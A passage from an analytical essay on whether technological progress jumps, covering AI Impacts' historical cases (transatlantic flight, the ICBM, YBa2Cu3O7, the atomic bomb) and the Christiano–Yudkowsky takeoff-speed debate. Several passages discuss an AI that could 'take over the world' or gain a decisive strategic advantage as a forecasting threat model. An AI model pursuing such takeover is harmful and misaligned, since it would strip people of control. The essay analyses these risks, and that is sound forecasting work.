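Perhaps the most important difference is what the researchers count as one technology. Park and Magee define a domain as a set of artefacts that serve a particular function using a particular body of knowledge. Ships and aeroplanes both carry people across the Atlantic, but they use different knowledge and so belong to different domains. A jump that happens when one replaces the other does not appear in either domain's record. At least five of AI Impacts' ten events involved such a replacement: the two telegraph cables, the transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the ballistic missile. When an aeroplane first crossed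 the Atlantic faster than ships, the speed of delivering a military payload jumped by 351 years. By contrast, the record for aeroplane speed alone had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, and that one was 19 years.

However, replacing one technology with another does not always cause a jump. In a 2008 study of energy technology, quoted in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, Koh and Magee grouped technologies by function. They found rates of progress so consistent that they hesitated to accept theories of clear breaks between technological eras. The bandwidth of transatlantic cables also kept growing without a jump when optical fibre replaced copper.

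## What caused the largest jumps, and did they matter at once?

The ten large robust jumps in the AI Impacts survey had different causes. Four happened when a technology already in use elsewhere first crossed an ocean: the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 came from new discoveries in physics. The other four, the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge, seem to have happened mainly because somebody wanted an exceptionally large object and could pay for it.

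If Christiano is right that innovations start small, a jump should usually come well before the technology matters much economically or militarily, and most of the funding should come between those two points. So for each jump, it helps to know who paid for it, how many others were attempting the same thing, and how long it took to matter.

### Aeroplanes and missiles cross the Atlantic

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until June 1919, when the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, roughly four times that of the fastest liner, and estimates that the jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

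The jump came from longer range rather than a sudden gain in speed. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could apparently reach about 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the best liners in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Between 1903 and 1919, the speed of a long flight rose about fourfold, while the range had to rise roughly ten thousandfold.

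The metric is the speed of an Atlantic crossing, but an aircraft's speed couldn't count until it had enough range to cross nonstop. Sixteen years of improvement in speed therefore appeared in the record all at once. Crossing in stages was too slow to set a record. An American seaplane did so a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, but the whole journey took 23 days, far longer than a liner needed.

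The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, which it suspended during the First World War, and several teams were preparing to fly when peace returned. Liner companies had competed for speed records for decades, during which the record rose in small steps. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that metrics jump less when people pay attention to them. The 1919 flight fits that idea rather badly, because an aeroplane beat the liners fourfold despite all the effort to make them faster.

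Air travel took about three more decades to replace the liners. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the ocean from 1945, when landplanes took over from flying boats, which carried only a tiny number of rich and important passengers. It reports 312,000 passengers in 1950. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, companies began to abandon liner services only in the 1950s.

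The intercontinental ballistic missile crossed the same kind of threshold, but here the laws of motion also set a minimum speed. The Soviet Union first successfully tested its R-7 in August 1957. By Grace's figures, the missile cut weapon delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at around 10,000 knots and the jump at around 500 years of progress.

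A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels

distance = v² ÷ g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an airliner that raised the record in 1945, managed 288. An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a slow missile falls into the sea. To count as a jump of less than a hundred years, the first missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

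Even so, the jump was not inevitable. It happened because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and could not do the same job until they were already far ahead. If aeroplanes had improved as quickly, the missile would have been only a small advance on them.

Somebody who followed the right trends could probably have predicted both events. The prize for a transatlantic flight shows that people thought it was coming, and graphs of aeroplane speed and range would have given a rough idea of when it would happen and how large the jump would be. For the missile, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) describes rockets that climbed higher and higher between 1946 and 1957, with no surprising progress over the period as a whole. A forecaster could have calculated the speed a missile needed to cross the ocean and estimated when rockets would reach it, but could not have made this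 prediction from a graph of the fastest crossings so far.

The missile also mattered much sooner than the transatlantic flight. The two strongest military powers were already spending heavily on intercontinental missiles, and the United States launched its first, the Atlas, in the same year as the R-7. The R-7 entered service in 1959, only two years after its first launch. It was a poor weapon, though. The website New Space Economy reports that crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare it for launch and that better designs quickly replaced it.

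### A warmer superconductor

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, when they saw mercury lose its resistance at about 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years, the highest known temperature for a superconductor rose slowly to just under 30 kelvin, and physicists understood the standard theory, published in 1957, to rule out anything much warmer. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93.

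The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020). At that rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one, so the record jumped 140 years ahead of the trend. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before. Grace sees the new material more as the start of a faster trend than as a one-off leap.

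The order of events doesn't quite fit the idea that attention smooths progress. The 1986 ceramic was a theoretical surprise but only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. It led to a rapid series of discoveries in similar materials, which produced the much larger jump. So the biggest advance came after other researchers knew where to look. Perhaps a newly opened area offers a few large gains that the first researchers can make quickly, and progress becomes smoother only after that.

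The new record looked economically important because 93 kelvin is above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant. But engineers need other properties besides a high superconducting temperature. Defects in YBa2Cu3O7 can weaken or destroy its superconductivity, and Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7*, were still studying how those defects behave. The paper mentions "renewed interest" in this family of materials for the next generation of superconducting magnets. The word "renewed", 39 years after the breakthrough, suggests that commercial use has been slow, although one remark in a physics paper is weak evidence about a market.

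Grace wonders whether large revisions in basic science are especially likely to cause jumps, because the superconductor and the atomic bomb both followed such a revision. She is not convinced, because she counts about 70 discoveries of similar standing in the twentieth century, and probably few of them immediately gave anyone a new capability.

### A gun and a bridge

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with a gun whose shells rose 42.3 kilometres. AI Impacts measures this as a 227-year jump in altitude. The researchers found only one earlier gun, from 1914, that might have held the record, so they may have missed others. But if the improvement had been spread evenly over those four years, each year's gain would still have been more than 50 years ahead of the trend.

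The Paris Gun was not much use as a weapon. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, which may explain why it accepted these limitations. Grace suggests that a gun like this might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. In that case, the jump came more from a change in what people wanted than from new technical ability. The gun did have one important consequence. The Treaty of Versailles banned it, and the German army's search for a replacement led to the V-2 rocket.

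The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, has a main span of about 3,500 feet. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* describes this as nearly double the previous record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* makes it a 132-year jump, although the earlier trend is so irregular that the exact figure means little. The bridge's new, more flexible design saved nearly $10 million, but demand probably mattered at least as much. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* reports that suburban growth and the popularity of cars had produced a public outcry for more roads and bridges, and that a public authority with the means to respond commissioned one across the Hudson.

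The bridge was useful on the day it opened, so it is a clear exception to the rule that jumps start out unimportant. The jump was also easy to foresee, since the design dated from 1924 and anyone who had seen the plans knew how long the span would be. Its economic effect was large for New York but small for the world, because a longer span in one place does not make bridges elsewhere cheaper.

### The Wright Flyer

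The Wright Flyer is not among the ten jumps, because powered aeroplanes had no earlier trend to jump from. It is still the most commonly used example of a small group changing the world, and Christiano and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from it.

Aeroplanes had little practical use for several years after the Wright brothers built the Flyer, which flew hundreds of feet at about the speed of a good ocean liner. Airways' *The History of Commercial Flight* dates the first flight with a passenger to May 1908. The first scheduled service with a paying passenger began on 1 January 1914, more than a decade after the Flyer's first flight, and crossed the bay between Tampa and St Petersburg, Florida.

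Much of the money came with the First World War. The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue say the war strongly stimulated commercial aviation. Armies began to use air power strategically, manufacturers quickly introduced better aircraft, and the war left behind thousands of unemployed pilots and a stock of surplus machines. Aeroplanes then improved much as we would expect in an industry. AI Impacts finds that the airspeed record rose fairly steadily from 1903 until 1956, by an average of 16 miles per hour each year.

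In the 2021 conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said that the Wright Flyer was as good an example as an atomic bomb. Christiano answered that people had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that flight became more like an industry along the way. On his account, the Wrights' team was small because the immediate reward was small. The small team is alarming to a forecaster because it suggests that two people in a workshop can overtake everyone else, but if a first aeroplane could have carried mail across the Atlantic, shipping companies and governments would have had good reason to build one before the Wrights did.

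The dates fit this account well. When aeroplanes first mattered militarily, states at war were paying for them, and by the time they took passengers from ocean liners, aviation had been a large industry for decades. The dates don't show why so few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903. People may have stayed away because early aeroplanes would be of little use, or because they doubted that anyone could build one. The second explanation is more worrying, because people can have the same doubts about an invention that would be valuable immediately.

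Yudkowsky focuses on the first device that works. He thinks about building something that "goes foom", his phrase for a sudden, self-driven rise in power, and that bypasses the world economy instead of gradually adding to it. On this reading, the years between 1903 and 1914 are evidence about aeroplanes in particular. An aeroplane cannot build airfields, train pilots or design its successor, so its progress had to wait for people to do those things. A device that needed less help could become important much sooner after it first worked.

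Both readings are consistent with what happened. Yudkowsky is right that nobody in 1902 could have predicted from a graph of trains and ships that flight was about to begin. But somebody who ignored the news in 1903 still had more than ten years to notice before aeroplanes affected a war, and several decades before they affected the liner business, so the first working aeroplane served as a warning. Whether another technology would give similar warning depends on how much outside investment it needs after its first success, which we cannot learn from the history of aviation.

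### The atomic bomb

Christiano considered nuclear weapons the most extreme case he found plausible. He described it as one where somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The question is how exceptional the bomb was.

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this number rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that this jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress on the past trend, and the other curves the researchers tried still gave more than 3,000 years.

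Most of this jump comes from physics. Ordinary explosives release energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules, while a nuclear bomb releases it by splitting atomic nuclei. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nothing falls in the wide gap between their energy densities. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel in her table, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source in the table stores more than 580,000, and uranium stores about 80 million.

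By these figures, the first bombs were very inefficient. At 4,500 times the effectiveness of TNT, they released about 21,000 megajoules per kilogram of bomb, roughly one four-thousandth of the energy in a kilogram of uranium. The bomb began as a bad prototype, as Christiano's view predicts, but even that prototype was thousands of times more effective than any other explosive.

The energy gap does not fully explain the jump, because a powerful new method can start out hardly better than the old ones. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat the piston cars won by only a little and then kept improving. Nuclear weapons were less likely to start with a small improvement. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, and the reaction dies out unless there is enough material (the critical mass), packed closely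 enough, to catch them. Grace concludes that however slowly people had worked on the problem, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

A commenter on her post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. With lower-grade plutonium, the bomb blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted, and the United States later built a small weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. This is a fair correction to the claim about critical mass, but it weakens the explanation of the jump less. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett still seems comparable to other nuclear weapons in explosive power per unit of weight, which is the metric that jumped. A weak bomb would also have come first only if it were much easier to make, and uranium and plutonium were so scarce in 1945 that there was little reason to use them on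 one.

The timing was also unusual. Most physicists began to think nuclear weapons were plausible only in about 1939, after the discovery of fission, and within a few years the American government was spending heavily on them. The Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, by Grace's estimate. About 90% of that went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. Much of the expense was probably due to haste. The project developed several methods of enriching uranium in parallel, which accounted for about half of its cost, and other countries later built their weapons for much less.

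The Manhattan Project had to build factories before it could have a working bomb, whereas the Wrights had a working aeroplane before there were factories to make them. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. Nobody outside the project saw a series of weaker bombs gradually improve.

### Was the bomb a bargain?

A military planner might care less about explosive power per kilogram than about explosive power per dollar, and on that measure the bomb was not clearly an advance. AI Impacts made these rough estimates, in approximately 2014 dollars:

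| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is biased against the atomic bomb in some ways. The figures for ammonium nitrate and TNT cover only the explosive material, while those for nuclear weapons cover the whole bomb. Grace also notes that one aeroplane could deliver an atomic bomb, whereas delivering the same explosive power in small bombs took many aeroplanes and crews, which seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. Destruction per dollar may therefore have jumped even though explosive energy per dollar did not. By 1950 American planners regarded nuclear weapons as relatively cheap, although apparently nobody had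 checked whether they were.

*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) finds that the bomb's history doesn't fit the theory that people build things as soon as they are worth building, although the similar costs could be taken as support for it. In that theory, every project gets slightly cheaper each year and somebody takes it up when it first becomes a fairly good deal, so nothing is suddenly a fantastic deal. But nobody had considered an atomic bomb in earlier years and decided that it cost too much. A few years before the project, physicists didn't generally believe that one was possible, and once governments took the idea seriously, they were willing to spend a noticeable share of national income on it.

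She also offers a more speculative explanation. The bomb might have been good value if developed slowly, but the wartime American government kept paying more to have it sooner, until most of that value was lost. If so, there was a large and sudden opportunity, even though the cost per ton in 1946 was unremarkable. This is hard to test, but it does explain why later programmes were cheaper.

Christiano's own argument also relied on costs. He said that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would be a significant but not extreme improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb took a large fraction of the military resources of a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the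 United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the project was only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending.

The correction matters more than Christiano seems to have allowed. If the project had consumed most of the world's military budget, the size of the effort could explain the size of the jump. But it consumed only a couple of per cent. By Christiano's definition, which compares the work of finding an idea with the work already done, the bomb was an innovation in one of the best-funded activities in the world. It was still far beyond the means of a small group, so he can fairly say that a jump this important needed a rich state behind it.

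Yudkowsky had already asked, with some sarcasm, whether Christiano would also like to dismiss the atomic bomb, since it arguably had not changed the outcome of the war or done much that large numbers of conventional bombs could not. He said the United States had bluffed Japan into believing it could drop one every week. He was sure somebody could draw a graph that made nuclear weapons look like ordinary progress, especially by plotting destruction per unit of the whole industry's spending.

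The estimates of cost per ton of explosive do not show that nuclear weapons continued an earlier trend, because AI Impacts had no long series of explosive prices before 1945 and so could not measure a jump in cost. Its reason for examining cost did not depend on hindsight, since theories of gradual progress predict smooth costs more strongly than smooth explosive density. Cost per unit is a sensible thing to track, but a planner who tracked only that in 1945 would have missed that one aeroplane could now destroy a city.

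The bomb seems to be the most extreme case so far, but it is harder to defend calling it a limit on what could happen. The jump required a gap in what physics allows, no cheap, weak version to build first, a late discovery, and a rich country at war. That combination is rare, but there is no reason in the history to think a later technology could not combine as many such conditions or more.

### How much the jumps mattered at the time

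Transatlantic flight took about three decades to replace ocean liners, and the superconductor still seems not to have reached its main market. The Paris Gun was nearly useless, and the Great Eastern lost money for years. A forecaster who followed only economic or military effects would have been right to ignore these jumps when they happened.

The bridge, the bomb and the telegraph cable of 1866 were important almost immediately, and the missile within a few years. All of them took years of work and a great deal of money before the first success, which agrees with Christiano's view that important things take a lot of work. But he also expected that work to make progress smoother, and in these cases it did not. Most of the effort on the bomb went into reaching the minimum needed for a usable weapon, so spending rose for years while the number of usable weapons stayed at zero.

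Ten events are too few to establish this as a rule, but they suggest that a large and sudden effect is most likely when an expensive project is useless until it is finished. Anyone who can see the money being spent on such a project has some warning. New Yorkers could watch their bridge go up, but the Manhattan Project was secret, and most people first heard of the atomic bomb after it destroyed Hiroshima.

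## Why would progress become smoother as money and people arrive?

Christiano thinks that money usually makes progress smoother, and there are four main reasons why it might. People tend to find the large, easy gains early, which leaves smaller ones for later. A busy field makes many small improvements, so its good and bad years partly cancel out. If a technology is valuable, somebody can profit from a weaker version before the strong one exists. And once a field already spends a lot, it is hard for anyone to multiply total spending suddenly. Money does not guarantee smooth progress, though, since the atomic bomb and the George Washington Bridge both had large budgets and were both sudden jumps.

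### The easy gains go first

Sorting a list by computer is an unusually clear example. In 1945 Konrad Zuse and John von Neumann each independently wrote down a sorting method. Zuse's insertion sort puts items into place one at a time, and makes about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million names. Von Neumann's merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and needs about 19 million. Mathematicians have since proved that no method based on comparing pairs of items can guarantee to finish in fewer than about 18.5 million. So an improvement of more than ten thousandfold was available in 1945, but methods of this kind can now improve by less than 3%.

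Few technologies have such a definite limit, but Christiano expects a similar pattern elsewhere. In a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that only starts working once its builders hear about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano thought this would happen all the time to individual projects but not at the frontier, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. A team that is behind can improve suddenly by copying the leaders, who have nobody to copy. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a project that someone had singled out because it worked.

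But a new approach can bring a new supply of easy gains, as the superconducting ceramic of 1986 did for physicists. Even in sorting, some methods don't compare items at all, so the 18.5 million limit does not apply to them. Christiano answers that a faster-improving technology can overtake the established one without a big jump if people start using it while it is still slightly worse. If they wait until it is far better, the best performance in use will jump. He expects people to switch early, which seems reasonable for products they can buy and compare. They can't switch early when the new technology cannot do the job at all until it is far ahead, as with rockets crossing the Atlantic.

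### How far does averaging help?

Suppose that improvements of equal size arrive at random, λ of them in an average year. The number that arrive in any particular year then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is √λ. As a share of the average,

relative variation = √λ ÷ λ = 1/√λ

With 4 improvements a year, progress typically varies by 50% from one year to the next. With 400, it varies by 5%.

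This explains why a busy field has steadier years, but it doesn't explain why jumps would become rarer, since this model already has practically none. To make ten years of progress in one year, even the small field would need 40 improvements, when it averages 4 a year. Large jumps require some improvements to be much bigger than others.

They probably are. One reader of the 2021 conversations objected that new technologies have heavy-tailed effects, meaning that a few very large gains make up much of the total. If so, it is little comfort that most inventions displace nothing. A standard way to model this is to let the chance that an improvement exceeds size x fall in proportion to x^(−α). The number α is called the tail exponent, and a lower value means more giants. If α is above 2, the square-root rule still holds for large numbers of improvements. Between 1 and 2, the average size is finite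 but the standard deviation is infinite, so we need another measure of typical spread. The random part of a total of N improvements then grows like N^(1/α), while the total itself grows like N:

relative variation ∝ N^(1/α) ÷ N = N^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.5, the variation shrinks as N^(−1/3), so a hundredfold rise in N cuts it about 4.6-fold instead of tenfold. A field that started at 50% would end at about 11% instead of 5%, and a tenfold cut would take a thousandfold rise in N. If α is below 1, averaging no longer smooths progress, and the single largest improvement can be a big part of the total however many improvements there are.

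The same model shows how often jumps happen. Let the smallest improvement have size 1. With α = 1.5 the average size is then 3, and the field makes 3N units of progress in an average year. The expected number of single improvements each year that are worth at least ten years of progress is

N × (30N)^(−1.5) ≈ 1 ÷ (164 × √N)

A field with 4 improvements a year has such a jump about every 330 years, and a field with 400 has one about every 3,300 years. So jumps become rarer in a crowded field, as Christiano claims, even when gains are heavy-tailed.

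But much of this smoothing comes from measuring jumps in years of progress. An improvement of 120 units equals ten years of progress in the small field but only about five weeks in the large one, where improvements of at least that size arrive about every three years. If a jump of 120 units is enough to win a war or bankrupt an industry, the large field is more dangerous, even though its graph is smoother.

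Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky estimated a tail exponent, but in comments on their exchange, Christiano made a rough guess that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on algorithms that people care about, and that this share falls as people care more. His figure is not far from the 14% that Grace found for large robust jumps, although the two cover different things.

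Averaging also smooths progress less when improvements are not independent. Suppose a field makes 400 improvements a year, but they come in bursts of 25, each set off by one discovery. The field then has 16 independent events a year, so progress varies by 25% (1/√16) instead of 5% (1/√400). The wave of new superconductors after 1986 was a burst of this kind.

Shared causes can be worse, because adding people doesn't get rid of them. Suppose that N equally large projects each have a standard deviation equal to their average yearly gain, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variation in their total is

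√((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

If N equally variable projects are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average progress is 1/√N of a single project's. Projects can be correlated because they share inputs. If every laboratory uses the same chips, for example, a better chip will help all of them in the same year. With a correlation of only 0.04, the standard deviation of the average falls from 53% of a single project's with 4 projects to 21% with 400, and it can never go below 20%.

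Some kinds of dependence make progress smoother. In house-building, for example, a leap in one stage has to wait for the others. The effect is different when one improvement sets off others.

### Wright's law

Many industries follow Wright's law, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which means all the units ever made. The American engineer Theodore Wright, who was not one of the brothers behind the Flyer, described it for aircraft in 1936. If x is cumulative production and c is the cost of one unit, then

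c = a × x^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how quickly costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the industry has made ten units or ten million.

The formula doesn't mention time, so it doesn't by itself explain why costs often fall by a steady percentage each year. That requires production to grow exponentially. If yearly output is q × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t the time in years, then adding up all past output gives (q/g) × e^(gt). Cumulative production therefore grows at the same rate g. Putting this into Wright's law gives

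c ∝ e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential decline in cost. Suppose costs fall by 20% per doubling and production doubles every two years. Each year brings half a doubling, so the cost is multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.894, and falls by about 10.6%. If output stopped growing, this steady decline would end. An industry that had made ten years' worth of output at a constant rate would need another ten years to double its total, and then twenty.

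Wright's law describes a trend and is compatible with jumps. In this example, an invention that halved the cost overnight would lower it as much as 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, putting the industry about six years ahead. A sudden cut of two thirds would put it ten years ahead, enough for AI Impacts to count it. Costs could then go on falling by 20% per doubling from the new level. The law also doesn't show how much of the decline is caused by production, because a fall in cost for any other reason also tends to raise output, as cheaper goods sell better.

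### Why large budgets are hard to multiply

If progress depends on doublings of cumulative effort, the amount someone spends matters less than its ratio to what others have already spent. A laboratory that puts $10 million into a problem on which one programmer has spent $100,000 doubles the total more than six times at once. The same $10 million adds only 0.01% to the total in a field where others have already spent $100 billion. To raise that total a hundredfold, someone would need to spend about $10 trillion, close to a tenth of what the world produces in a year.

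Christiano used this kind of reasoning to explain why DeepMind had moved so far ahead in Go, where a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. He also told Yudkowsky that their views would move closer together if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. That would multiply cumulative spending by eleven, which is about 3.5 doublings. If cumulative spending had previously doubled every two years, and each doubling brought the same amount of progress, that year would bring seven years of progress without any new idea.

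Yudkowsky suggested that the limit might not apply if the decisive technology lay on a "weird outskirt" of the field, where somebody could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Total spending would hardly change, but spending on that technology would rise very quickly. The Manhattan Project, for example, was a small part of munitions spending but an enormous increase in spending on nuclear weapons. Christiano agreed that his own view predicts the opposite for AI, with the most powerful systems coming from the middle of the well-funded part of the field.

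This seems to me the weakest point in the argument about spending, because whether a field is crowded depends on where you draw its boundary.

 
In 1903 hardly anyone was working on aeroplanes, but quite a few people were working on flight if we include balloons and airships.

More funding also has to produce more ideas for progress to become smoother. In a follow-up discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Yudkowsky agreed that important things often take a lot of work, but said that core researchers often don't scale well past about 50 people. If he is right, a hundredfold rise in funding may bring far less than a hundredfold rise in independent improvements, which would weaken both the averaging and the spending arguments.

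### Somebody sells the weaker version first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano used an economic argument to support his claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first. If a group can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would transform the world but could not take it over. That earlier group would earn enormous profits for six months. The strongest system therefore arrives in a world that already has systems nearly as good.

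This works only if the weaker version is cheaper to develop and delivers a good part of the benefit. Somebody with money must also recognise the opportunity, have permission to sell the product, and have enough time to earn back their investment before the better version replaces it.

Christiano allows for an exception when a project has very high fixed costs, which someone must pay before making even one unit. Developers can often avoid these by accepting higher running costs, such as by building the first few units by hand and putting off a factory until the product sells. But if the fixed cost is a significant share of a country's output and developers can't make that trade, the first version may have to be far better than anything before it. The atomic bomb comes close to this, but Christiano thinks such cases are rare.

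Yudkowsky objected that a predecessor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also noted that a nuclear reactor almost able to sustain a chain reaction preceded the first one that could by only an hour. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology earlier systems would contain, but was predicting that they could do practically the same thing as later ones.

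That reply answers the point about ingredients but makes the claim harder to check in advance, because we have to know what counts as practically the same. Bitcoin is a mixed example because it may have had no close predecessor, but it started tiny and took years to become valuable, as Christiano expects of innovations.

Yudkowsky also doubted that close competitors exist as reliably as the argument requires. Christiano and colleagues record his example of Steve Jobs, who by Yudkowsky's account could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite being able to offer almost unlimited money. Yudkowsky was relying on his memory of a conversation, so the story is weak evidence, and Christiano didn't see why differences between people should be much evidence about technologies. Carl Shulman, who was also in the discussion, thought Jobs was about what one would expect from ordinary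 statistics, because very few people are exceptional in several ways at once. He suggested using data on innovations instead, which led him to expect leading technologies to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. A lead that short would usually not count as a jump in the AI Impacts survey, but it could still matter in a fast-moving field.

Regulation can also make a weaker version unprofitable. Yudkowsky argued that the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get past the bureaucracy. In his example, a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. Christiano replied that better technology could still improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse to build them,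 but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. His answer is convincing for factory equipment but less so for medicine or housing, where getting permission may take longer than inventing the product.

### The car that handles 99% of situations

A partial version of a technology can be nearly worthless even when it is legal. In the exchange between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky called a self-driving car that does very well in 99% of road situations "economically almost worthless". Christiano, who was discussing the language model GPT-3, replied that its lack of intelligence was a much bigger problem than its failure to cover every case.

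A simple calculation shows why 99% is not enough. Suppose a journey contains 100 separate situations, and the car must handle all of them without help:

| Share of situations handled | Share of journeys completed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

The car becomes useful within a fairly narrow range of failure rates. But if the failure rate halves every year, moving from one row of the table to the next takes about 3.3 years, so the car would go from useless to fairly reliable over six or seven years. That is quick but not sudden. A threshold in usefulness makes the change happen in less time, and how abrupt it looks depends on how fast the underlying technology is improving.

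Customers can also change the job to suit the machine. Yudkowsky said that a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic could gain a lot from 99% self-driving cars, but he thought real governments would not let anyone build such a city. Christiano's argument applies where businesses can find a simpler setting, such as a mine or a private road, because the weaker version has a market there. Yudkowsky thinks incomplete general AI will be worth little for a similar reason.

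### Do investors notice in time?

All of this assumes that people with money can see what is coming. On 20 September 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that financial markets were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer. He had read about the company several weeks earlier, and he asked why investors had not sold gradually as the news spread, if wise investors make change smooth. Far more people can trade shares than can start a semiconductor firm, so he expected investors in AI to do even worse. He thought markets had also reacted too late to Covid and the mortgage crisis.

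Christiano replied the next day that the market had dropped 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky accepted that a fall of about 2% was close to noise, and said he had meant the larger swings in investments closer to Evergrande.

Share prices are a poor test of the argument. In a well-functioning market, prices jump on news rather than declining smoothly and predictably, because traders who saw a decline coming would sell at once. Products, by contrast, take time to build, and early versions leave a record of gradual progress whether or not the market has priced them correctly. Yudkowsky is still right that information can be public for weeks without investors acting on it. But the weaker-version argument requires only that one group see the opportunity and get the money, which is much easier when the early version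 is cheap than when it costs billions.

A group can also miss an opportunity because it does not know a crucial fact. The investor Peter Thiel calls important information a "secret" if few or no people have found it and it gives its owner an advantage. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked whether the Wright brothers had known a secret, or whether everyone knew roughly where to look and that the discovery would not make them rich. Christiano thought the Wrights knew a little that others did not, but he doubted that a small secret could be worth much in an area that many people had already searched.

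Bensinger answered that even a perfectly efficient market is not omniscient. If physics had made a nuclear weapon easy to build but hard to think of, one person might have built it in secret, and no amount of investment in ordinary explosives would have prevented that. This seems correct, and it limits the economic arguments, which give reasons to expect people to exploit known opportunities early but apply much less to opportunities nobody has imagined.

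Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the historical record is still evidence about new technologies. If, across many fields, new facts very rarely have a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if we don't know it, and we should expect it to hold in the next field too. He used 5% as an illustrative starting probability for such an effect, to be revised as one learns the details of a technology.

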